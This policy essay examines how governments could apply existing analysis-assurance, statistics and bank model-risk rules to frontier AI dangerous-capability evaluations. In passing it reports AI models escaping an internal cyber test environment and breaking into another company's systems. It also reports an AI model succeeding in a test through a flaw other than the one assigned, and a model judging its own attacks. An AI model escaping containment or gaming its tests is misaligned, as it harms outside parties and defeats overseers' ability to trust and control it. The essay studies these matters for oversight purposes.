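# Quality assurance for frontier AI evaluation results used in government policy

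## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the decisions that rest on them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most such tests concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or the automation of AI research. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and can exceed 200 pages. Government institutes and specialist outside organisations also run tests, and legislators, regulators and ministers increasingly act on the results. Governments already have rules for checking their own analysis before anyone relies on it, as do statistical offices for official figures and banks for their quantitative models (calculations that turn data into estimates). How well AI test results would meet such rules depends first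 on what the tests are and who uses them.

The Washington think tank CSIS writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens something that was holding a particular actor back from a particular harm. In its example, an AI model that explains uranium enrichment has not given anybody a centrifuge. A good test would therefore name the actor, the harm and the tools the actor already has. Most benchmarks test only whether an AI model can complete a task, so someone has to judge the rest.

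### The main kinds of test

Question sets cost the least to run. In the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, an AI model answers multiple-choice questions that include images. Experts who took the test averaged 22.1%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Mythos 5.1. Other sets test knowledge that nobody has put online. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such set, TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures they had used, planted errors in them and asked what had gone wrong. The set has 156 questions, and OpenAI treats 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts, as its warning line.

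Agent tasks give an AI model a computer, tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target system. In OpenAI's hardest, less structured version, staff gave the AI model Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised without offering hints. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release.

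In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from an AI model. Anthropic asked its panel to rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemists found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. A median score would hide this disagreement. There are seldom repeat tests to help resolve it, because red-teamers usually test each scenario only once, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

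Uplift trials come closest to answering CSIS's question. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others only existing tools like internet search, then compare their work. The result can depend on how much of the task researchers measure. CSIS cites one study in which AI help multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable virus-recovery protocol by 4.7, and a 153-person laboratory trial that found no significant effect on completing the task.

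Trials and full red-teaming take weeks, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a staged approach that starts with automated tests and uses the slower methods only if those tests find something worrying. AISI says it is an open question whether the quick tests reliably predict the results of the slow ones. If an automated test misses a dangerous capability, the evaluation could end there, without the slower methods being used.

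All of these methods depend on elicitation, which means getting an AI model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, more attempts or further training. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit the best performance a determined attacker might get. Safety training complicates this, because an AI model that refuses to answer a question looks as if it cannot. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biology tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without the refusals, so some of the published scores are for a version that nobody outside the testing programme can use.

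### From a transcript to a sentence

ExploitBench, a public benchmark that Lee and Brumley published in 2026, is a fairly clear example of how a claim gets made. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In Anthropic's runs, the AI model received a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and had 300 turns to build a working attack. The raw result is a transcript of everything the AI model wrote, each command it ran and what the computer returned.

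Software then grades the attempt. It checks for 16 "flags", which range from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. It repeats the checks with memory laid out differently each time, so that an address copied from one run gets no credit. Other tests need more judgement. AISI has a second language model mark open-ended answers against a rubric that experts wrote, and calibrates its marks against those of human experts. In ExploitGym, another cyber benchmark, a successful attack counts only if an AI judge finds that it used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same AI model that had made the attack.

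Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on each flaw five times in each of two set-ups, one in which the model worked without interruption and one in which the test software prompted it to continue if it stopped early. Of the 410 runs, 222 (54%) ended in a full exploit. Anthropic summarises this result and others in the card by saying that Mythos 5.1 has "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released". It still placed the model in the lower of two cyber-risk tiers. Neither tier's description contains a score. The upper tier requires complete, autonomous operations with novel offensive capability, and Anthropic's staff judged that they had not yet seen novel capability.

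Two days later OpenAI reported 100% for Astra on the same 41 flaws. Astra may well be the stronger attacker, but much of the gap could come from the scoring rule. OpenAI gave Astra full marks on a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeded. Under that rule, an AI model with a 54% chance of success on every attempt would get full marks on about 98% of the flaws (1 − 0.46⁵). In practice some flaws are harder than others, so successes cluster on the easier ones, and Mythos 5.1 would probably have scored below 98%, though still far above 54%. OpenAI also warned that its figure might be inflated. In one task Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, then got in by using a different historical flaw it recalled. OpenAI based its finding that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework, on wider evidence, including the browser attack.

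Refusals can shift a percentage just as much. Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench, or 63.46% after an adjustment for the questions it declined. Both scores are above the warning line, but if the line had been 55%, whether Astra exceeded it would have depended on how refusals were treated.

The wording of a conclusion can also vary within the same card. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on VCT, well over twice the expert average. Alongside that result, Anthropic wrote that the model's capabilities "may cross" its CB-1 threshold, which concerns significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that the question was difficult to settle "with full confidence" and that it treats such models as having crossed the threshold as a precaution. In the executive summary, which a busy official is most likely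 to read, the company judges that the model *has* CB-1 capabilities, but adds that it holds its judgement on these weapons with some uncertainty.

That official usually cannot trace the score back to the transcript. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, says that evaluators routinely discard the individual responses once they have the total score. A total score cannot show whether an AI model succeeded through skill, a faulty question or a memorized answer.

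### Who produces the results

Developers produce most dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its card in-house. The UK government's AISI tests AI models before and after release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with the major developers and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

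Third parties usually work at a developer's invitation. SecureBio tested Astra's biological knowledge for OpenAI, and the security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in real software and hardware, of which it solved 86. METR, a research non-profit, assessed for Anthropic how far Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. METR had access for ten business days and ran three tests of its own, but relied mainly on background trends and on material that Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

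*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes developers' reluctance to open their AI models to auditors, for reasons of trade secrecy and privacy. Its starkest example is the investigation of an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which AI models in an internal cyber evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices with seven agreed questions. They could not query the main AI model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

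Before it took its present name in February 2025, AISI wrote that the science of testing was "too nascent" for outside evaluators to certify an AI model as safe.

### How results reach decisions

The oldest route from evaluation results to decisions is through developers' own safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and nine of them set capability thresholds, the levels at which a safeguard or policy should change, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Such changes can happen quickly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said that a few days of internal results, together with expert assessments, had left it unable to rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. Underestimating a model's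 capability can expose people to attacks, while overestimating it can restrict users unnecessarily. Anthropic concedes that the wide safety margin it set for cyber requests blocks some harmless work.

In Europe, a regulator now backs the frameworks with legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Act's Code of Practice asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A test score can therefore affect whether Europeans may buy a product. A false alarm would deprive the provider of sales and its European customers of their tools, and the harm from a missed danger would extend beyond the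 EU.

American states have taken a different approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A developer that finds its AI model has crossed one of its own thresholds therefore has a legal duty to follow commitments that were once voluntary. It also has a reason to prefer a lower evaluation result, which would leave the public bearing the risk. The law's incident reporting requirement is narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger it because the law covers only certain grave harms outside an evaluation. New York has also legislated on frontier AI, while a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

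Federal policy was still largely voluntary in late 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, set up a scheme that gives evaluation scores a formal role. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that agencies had until 1 August to build a classified process for measuring cyber capability and to set the threshold above which an AI model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then gets access to the model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. A rejected draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). AISI estimates that its most thorough tests take several weeks, so 30 days leaves little time to repeat one. A score that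 is wrongly above the threshold delays the model's release, including to defenders who are waiting for it, while one that is wrongly below means the government loses its early access. King & Spalding reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want mandatory reporting and an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Other federal bills would require audits.

The US government can also act without any of these processes. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government placed both under export controls. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account,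 says that every AI model the company later tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is a basic one and seems to have been made after the government's decision. The government lifted the controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reimpose them, Cyber Security News (2026) reported. By then, customers around the world had lost access for more than two weeks.

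Briefings to ministers are the least visible route by which evaluation results influence decisions. AISI exists to give governments an empirical understanding of AI risk. In May 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete alone doubles every few months. A finding like this could plausibly shift money and staff towards cyber defence, although no written threshold links the estimate to that decision. If the estimate overstates the rate of growth, taxpayers fund the wrong priority, and if it understates it, hospitals or water companies may go without protection they need.

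### Results put to uses their producers did not specify

Few of these results were originally produced as evidence for a public decision. Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to measure how far AI models get in developing an exploit, and two companies then used it in deciding how to release a product. OpenAI set the warning thresholds for three new biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them. That is sensible for research, but a regulator that wanted to restrict a product would need a fixed threshold and a justification for it. Anthropic still reports a test of whether AI models can evade DNA-synthesis screening, although it increasingly doubts that the scores meaningfully indicate whether the models' designs would work in biology.

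In a footnote to its findings on Mythos 5.1, METR wrote that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's executive summary cites those findings as consistent with its view that the risk from automated AI research is low. Both statements are accurate. But Anthropic uses outside testers' input when it determines risk under its compliance framework, and it uses the same framework to meet California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. A preliminary assessment of research skills can therefore reach two regulators as support for a claim that METR did not set out to check, and neither regulator chose the tasks or said how large an error it could tolerate.

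## The assurance rules that governments, statisticians and banks already use

When a British civil servant commissions a forecast of prison numbers, government guidance asks them to agree with the analyst, before work begins, on the question and how much error is acceptable. It also asks them to record both in a specification document, which the commissioner signs. Statistical offices and banks have similar practices. Nobody wrote these rules for AI evaluations, so whether they apply to a test result depends on details such as who ordered the test and whether its output is an estimate or just a sum.

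### British government analysis

In August 2012 the Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would take over the InterCity West Coast rail franchise from Virgin Trains. The department cancelled the award in October, after finding mistakes in how it had calculated the money that bidders had to put at risk. The same month, the government asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments check their quantitative models.

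Macpherson found that checks varied a lot between and within departments, though he expected some variation because departments do different work with different risks. He recommended that every "business-critical" model, roughly one where an error could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage, should have checks suited to its risks and one named senior owner. He also recommended that advice to ministers should summarise the checks and confirm that the output suits the use, and that departments should say if there was no time for proper checks. HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015), which a cross-departmental group wrote to help staff follow these recommendations, includes them and extends them from quantitative models to all kinds of analysis.

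The book separates verification, which checks that an analysis is free of error and meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. For Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, confirming that the software correctly counted 222 full exploits in 410 runs would be verification. An analysis with a correct count could still fail validation if a minister could learn little about the risk to hospitals from attacks on one JavaScript engine.

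The Government Analysis Function, the cross-government network of analysts, published the current edition of *The AQuA Book* in 2025. This edition keeps the distinction and sets out six principles under the acronym RIGOUR.

| Principle | Meaning in the guidance | What it could mean for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | The same inputs give the results one would expect, allowing for random processes | Single attempts vary, but a second set of runs should give a similar success rate |
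| Independent | The work is as free of bias as possible and balances the views of stakeholders and experts | Developers are not the only people who judge the tests of their own products |
| Grounded in reality | Analyst and commissioner connect the analysis with its real consequences | Staff check that the target software has the protections of the official release |
| Objective | Engagement and challenge reduce bias in how people interpret the results | The commissioner sees the chemist's rating of 0 as well as the two higher ones |
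| Uncertainty-managed | Analysts identify, manage and communicate uncertainty throughout | The score comes with a range and a note on refusals |
| Robust | Results are free of error, within known uncertainty and accepted limitations | Somebody looks for successes that came from the wrong flaw, like Astra's |

"Independent" in this list means unbiased. The requirement for a second person comes from how the roles are divided. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person can hold several of these roles on quick or simple work, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

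The Government Analysis Function uses "shall" for requirements that apply in all circumstances and "should" for recommendations that a department must follow or explain why it has not. Under the relatively few "shall" requirements, someone independent must check all analysis, the analyst must document it and describe its limitations, and the approver must review the evidence of checking. The signed specification is a "should" recommendation.

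The book's legal basis is weaker than this language suggests. HM Treasury described the 2015 edition as further advice, not binding recommendations. The book gained authority through the UK government's *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025), a management standard for all analysis done within or on behalf of government. But the standard says only that analysts "should" follow the book's detailed guidance, even where the book itself says "shall". No Act of Parliament obliges departments to follow either document. They have force because each department's accounting officer, usually its permanent head, answers to Parliament for public resources and is accountable under Treasury rules for having proper assurance in place. An official who ignored the book would be more likely to face difficult questions from MPs than a lawsuit, although poor analysis can also help someone challenge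 the resulting decision in court.

An AI evaluation easily fits the book's definition of analysis. The Government Analysis Function defines analysis as collecting, manipulating and interpreting information for use in decisions, and its examples include scientific and engineering research. The functional standard sets a harder condition, that the work happens within government or on its behalf. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its evaluations qualify when they inform policy, as would a contractor's. The commissioning department remains accountable for meeting the book's requirements, even if the contractor does, checks and approves the analysis.

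A developer's system card does not meet that condition. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for its own purposes, and no department commissioned the work. The rules apply once an official quotes a score from the card in advice to a minister, because the advice is government analysis and the score is one of its inputs. The official should then check that the data suit the question, record the assumptions and say who agreed to them. The AQuA Book also gives advice on surrogate data, which are measurements of something related to the thing of interest, such as an exploit score used to represent the risk to a water company. Surrogate data add uncertainty, which experts can sometimes estimate. But the department cannot make Anthropic hand over its transcripts, so its checks on the score will usually be weaker than its checks on a test it commissioned.

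The 2025 edition adds advice on AI and other "black-box" systems that analysts use in their work, whose internal workings nobody can easily see or explain. This advice is easy to misapply to evaluations, where the AI model is what analysts are measuring. The book doesn't require AISI to explain how Astra works before reporting what Astra did. The advice does apply when an AI model grades the answers. Analysts should compare the grader's output with answers known to be right, consult subject experts and keep testing that the grader behaves as expected. An assurer would have had questions about Anthropic's ExploitGym runs, in which the same AI model made the attacks and judged them.

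### Official statistics and American information rules

Unlike the AQuA Book, the rules for British official statistics are backed by statute. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 requires the UK Statistics Authority to publish a Code of Practice for Statistics, whose principles are trustworthiness, quality and value. Trustworthiness concerns the people and organisations that produce the figures, who should be impartial and free of political pressure. Quality concerns data and methods. Value means that the figures help people answer the questions they have. The Authority's regulatory arm assesses statistics against the Code and accredits those that comply. Their producers then have a legal duty to keep complying.

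Nobody publishes AI evaluations as official statistics. The Act defines official statistics mainly by who produces them, and the producers include any government department, so read literally it might cover AISI's estimate of how fast cyber capabilities are growing. But in practice departments separate their official statistics from their research, and AISI publishes its figures as research. Companies' figures are outside the definition. AISI or a developer could still adopt the Code voluntarily, as some other organisations do. The Authority has also published guidance on applying trustworthiness, quality and value to quantitative models, and the Government Analysis Function directs analysts to it.

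The American rules cover a broader class of information, but only when a federal agency releases it to the public. Under the Information Quality Act of 2000, the White House budget office issued guidelines in 2002 on the quality, objectivity, utility and integrity of this information. When scientific or statistical information is "influential", meaning that it will clearly and substantially affect important public policies or private decisions, the agency has to be open enough about its data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the result. People affected by an error can ask the agency to correct it, but those who sue after a refusal have rarely succeeded.

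In 2004 the budget office added rules requiring agencies to have specialists review influential scientific information before releasing it, with stricter terms for the most consequential assessments. Some national security work is exempt, as is urgent health and safety information. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on "gold standard science", which lists nine qualities that federal science should have, including reproducibility, openness about error and uncertainty, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. The order puts senior appointees in charge of handling alleged violations, and many scientists objected that this invited political interference.

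Whether these rules cover an AI evaluation depends largely on whether an agency publishes the result. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced its evaluation of the Chinese AI model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a public website. The evaluation is therefore agency information under the 2002 guidelines, and it would need peer review if officials judged it influential. A company's system card would come under the guidelines only if an agency presented the card's findings as its own. The publication rules do not apply to the classified cyber scores that the June 2026 executive order introduced, because those scores are never made public. Yet the scores determine which AI models the government can see early, and outsiders cannot ask for a correction.

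### Bank supervision

Banks use quantitative models to estimate things like loan losses and the capital they need to survive a crisis. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on these models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

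Both versions concern "model risk". In SR 11-7, this meant the potential for harm from decisions based on a quantitative model that is wrong or misused. The new text limits the harm to financial consequences but still covers misuse. The Federal Reserve points out that a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if people apply it to the wrong problem. Regulators could misapply METR's preliminary findings on Mythos 5.1 in the same way.

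How closely a bank examines a quantitative model depends on its materiality, meaning what the model is for and how much weight its output has in business decisions. The most important models need "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. An outside reviewer whose findings the developer can redact might have the expertise and independence but lack the standing. Banks generally validate a quantitative model before first using it. If they cannot wait, they should tell users about its limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. They should also understand and test products they buy from vendors, even when the vendor withholds code or data, which is roughly the position of a government reading a system card.

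SR 26-2 has little formal force. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and writes that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, it adds that supervisors may still act over breaches of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", leaving banks to work out suitable controls for these systems themselves. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including both kinds.

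The British equivalent, supervisory statement SS1/23, is firmer. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued it in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own quantitative models. It sets out supervisors' expectations, not legal rules, but it contains no promise to withhold criticism. Banks are expected to identify their models, rank them by risk, have them independently validated and make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The statement has no general exclusion for AI.

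None of these regulators supervises AISI, CAISI or Anthropic, so bank rules can be applied to AI evaluations only by analogy. To see how far the analogy holds, suppose a government institute gives an AI model 40 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and counts 124 successes in 200 runs. The decision threshold, at which safeguards would change, is a 50% success rate.

SR 26-2 would exclude the AI model because it is generative. It would also exclude the score, 124 ÷ 200 or 62%, because the Federal Reserve doesn't count simple arithmetic as a model. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. That definition begins to fit when somebody uses the 62% to estimate how the AI model would perform on the much larger set of cyber tasks that attackers care about, or how many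 more successful attacks to expect. Such an estimate needs statistical theory and assumptions about how the 40 tasks were chosen.

Some evaluations end with a judgement in words, like Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" a threshold. SR 26-2 would not cover such a judgement because it is not a quantitative estimate. SS1/23 would be a better guide here because its wider definition includes qualitative outputs and inputs based on expert judgement. Under either text, most of the checking would go to the inference, since arithmetic such as 124 ÷ 200 is easy to get right.

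### The case against borrowing these rules

Probably the most serious objection to borrowing these rules is that they could do harm even if everybody followed them. Mature procedures could make an immature test look officially approved, and a minister who sees the word "assured" may stop asking questions. The bank regulators say in their footnote that generative AI is too new for their guidance, so it seems odd to apply that guidance to tests of generative AI, which are newer still. AISI also once called the science too new for certification.

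The footnote supports this argument less than it appears to. It concerns AI that banks use in their business, and although it excludes these systems from the guidance, its next sentence tells banks to govern them anyway. The Government Analysis Function calls for more assurance when a method is new, because nobody has yet seen how it fails. It also wants known limitations included in the assurance statement, the short record of checks that accompanies an analysis. An honest statement about an immature test would be uncomfortable to read, but a minister who had read it would be harder to mislead, though there is still a risk that the minister reads only the label.

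The lack of feedback is a harder problem. A bank that predicts loan defaults can count them a year later, but governments have no long record of AI-assisted biological attacks to compare with a virology score. The Federal Reserve suggests comparing a quantitative model with other models when its theory is hard to examine. Evaluators could similarly run two different tests of the same ability, but agreement between the tests would be weaker evidence than agreement with real events.

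The most thorough tests could use up most of the 30 days that the June executive order allows, so if a second team reviews the result, it may arrive after the decision. British and American guidance both allow for this. The Government Analysis Function accepts that the need for urgent analysis can outweigh the risk of poor quality, and otherwise asks departments to acknowledge openly when they ran out of time to check. That seems a modest requirement. Before the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an independent reader might have asked whether weaker AI models could produce the same exploit. Nobody can know whether the answer would have changed the decision, but finding out would have taken little effort compared with the loss of access that followed.

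These rules do not always prevent errors. The Department for Education's quality assurance missed an error in its national funding formula for schools for 2024-25, many years after the first AQuA Book was published. The department then reviewed what had gone wrong and published an external review, which praised the team for taking responsibility. The Government Analysis Function presents this as an example of good culture. This single case, selected for that purpose, is better evidence that the rules help departments admit mistakes than that they prevent them. Even that would be an improvement on AI evaluation results that nobody outside the developer can trace.

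Developers might also withdraw if cooperation became too burdensome, since CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. Most of the duties borrowed from existing rules would fall on the government that uses a result rather than the company that supplies it. But under any rulebook, an assurer will sometimes need transcripts or access that a company would rather not give.

Secrecy is a weaker excuse for skipping outside review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, criticises the same June order because it lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which AI models meet it, leaving no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, act as assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision.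 These centres already have secure facilities and defence department contracts, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable. The proposal shows that a classified result can have a second reviewer. It is more convincing on independence from developers than on independence from government, because the defence department funds these centres and also includes the agency whose standard they would be assessing.

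On balance, the objections justify adapting the rules and being modest about what they can prove, but they do little to justify letting the same people produce a result, check it and decide what it means.

### Guidance written for AI evaluations

Guidance specifically for AI evaluations has started to appear, and the European Union's has the most legal weight. According to *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is true of the test itself and does not come from a fault in the method. External validity means the result is also informative about the AI model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent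 results from the same materials and conditions.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The three requirements overlap well with the AQuA Book's verification, validation and repeatability, but they bind only the company. The Code does not require the Commission to have a second official check a developer's score before restricting a product because of it. The Code also sets no figure for how closely a repeat run must match the original, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether a result was reproducible.

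American guidance was still in draft at the end of 2026. The best known is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which CAISI released for comment on 30 January. It has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI called the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary, and said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". It asked readers which of the practices were established and which were still emerging. Comments closed on 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), dated the same day, presented researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform. By early December, NIST's list of announcements showed no final version.

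Other drafts cover related topics. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals, with comments due by 6 October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November and covers tests of how much AI helps people do something ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI). Comments on that draft are open until 22 February 2027. This series therefore has no finished American standard for either benchmarks or uplift trials that an agency could hold an evaluator to.

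The International Network has completed its document for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the July document as the group's first best-practice guidance. Under the guidance, evaluators should define what they want to measure before they start and inspect the test items by hand where possible. They should record every change they make to improve an AI model's performance, along with the reason and the effect on the results. If software does the grading, they should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

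Much of this would satisfy a government assurer. The International Network also warns that automation can pull evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score by machine, and away from the ones they care about. But the scope is narrow, excluding agent tests, red-teaming, assessments that need specialist expertise, uplift studies, and tests of how an AI model tends to behave rather than what it can do. The Network says that many of its practices also apply to agent tests, and refers readers to other documents for the additional problems those tests raise.

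The remainder is mostly automatically graded question sets. The most consequential results in 2026 came from other kinds of evaluation. OpenAI's Critical finding for Astra drew partly on the browser attack, which was an agent test, and ExploitBench also tests agents. AISI says the Network will give particular attention to agents in its next round of guidance.

Interpreting results is also out of scope. An evaluator could follow every step of the document, get the 62% in the invented example, and still have no guidance on whether 62% on those 40 tasks means the AI model has passed the 50% threshold for cyber capability in general. NIST's draft does include analysis and reporting, but it is mainly for the technical staff who run the tests. In British government analysis, the assurer and the commissioner would also have to be satisfied that the conclusion suited the decision.

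In a paper that AISI summarises, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by establishing what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. A British specification document should contain much the same information. INESIA's advice leaves the evaluator to work out what the decision-maker needs, but in Whitehall the decision-maker's side should help write the document and sign it.

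## Deciding how much checking is needed and what the evaluation must show

Before anyone writes that document, the department has to decide how much checking the result needs. That depends less on the test than on how somebody plans to use the score. In the invented test, for example, the AI model attempted each of 40 cyber tasks five times and had a success rate of 62%. Suppose a minister has announced that the government will restrict the model to vetted customers if its success rate on tasks of this kind is at least 50%.

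An official might give the 62% figure one line in a background briefing on cyber risk, the institute might publish it in a report on AI trends, or the minister might use it to decide on the restriction.

### Grading the use

The Government Analysis Function lists ten factors for deciding how much assurance a piece of analysis needs. Some, such as novelty and complexity, describe the analysis itself, so they are the same for all three uses. Tests of AI agents are new and complex, so they take more effort to check and sometimes need outside specialists. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, uses a similar concept, inherent risk, which rises with a model's complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions.

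Other factors, on which the three uses differ, concern consequences. They include the financial, legal or reputational damage an error could do, the effect on the public, and how heavily the decision relies on this one result. A score that forms part of a broad evidence base needs less assurance than one that decides the matter alone, although the evidence base as a whole may still need a lot. American bank regulators judge materiality by only two factors, purpose and "exposure", their term for the weight of the output in decisions.

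| | Background briefing | Published trends report | Trigger for a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible damage from an error | A few readers get a slightly wrong picture | Many readers do, and the institute loses credibility | Lawful users lose access, or a dangerous product stays on sale |
| Weight of the 62% | One line among many sources | A main finding | Settles the decision |
| Purpose | General awareness | Public information | A legal limit on a company's product |
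| Exposure | Small | Hard to know in advance | Every customer and every potential victim |
| Materiality | Low | Medium, or high if others reuse the figure | High |
| Suitable checks | A colleague outside the project confirms the figure and its caveats | The same, and another team reviews the tasks, scoring and wording | All of these, and outside experts judge whether the tasks suit the decision |

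The trends report is the hardest to grade because the institute cannot know who will use the figure or for what. The Government Analysis Function says that analysis with many uses, such as population projections, may need more checking than any single decision would suggest. If an official uses the report's 62% figure to justify a restriction, that is a new use, and the old grade no longer applies. The Federal Reserve advises banks facing a new use to analyse it and its limitations, and to review whether their existing controls are still adequate.

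When the level of checking depends on how a result is used, someone who wants to avoid a long review can call a figure "background" even if it is the one the minister is most likely to remember. Reviewers can test that label by asking whether the advice would change if the score were 30% instead of 62%. If it would, the score needs the checks required for results that influence advice.

Analysts can make errors less likely by checking more, but they can seldom reduce the damage an error would do, since the minister decides what depends on the score. The Government Analysis Function tells departments not to tolerate a high risk from such errors. They should add checks or, if they can't, consider not using the result for that purpose, and a commissioner who goes ahead anyway should fully understand the risk. For the minister, this could mean treating the 62% as one piece of evidence among several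 rather than as a trigger. If time is short, analysts should deal with the greatest risks first and tell the commissioner which ones remain.

### Keeping a register

A department can only grade the uses it knows about. British departments and their arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year. Each entry gives the model's name, its purpose and links to anything already public. A department can leave out a model for reasons such as national security, commercial interests or unfinished policy, but only with the recorded agreement of the director of analysis. Banks commonly keep fuller inventories, which help them understand the risk of each quantitative model and of all of them together.

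A test result that triggers a restriction would be business-critical as the Government Analysis Function uses the term. The published lists cover models, but the same guidance defines a model broadly, as a tool for studying or understanding part of the real world, so a department could reasonably list a set of cyber tasks.

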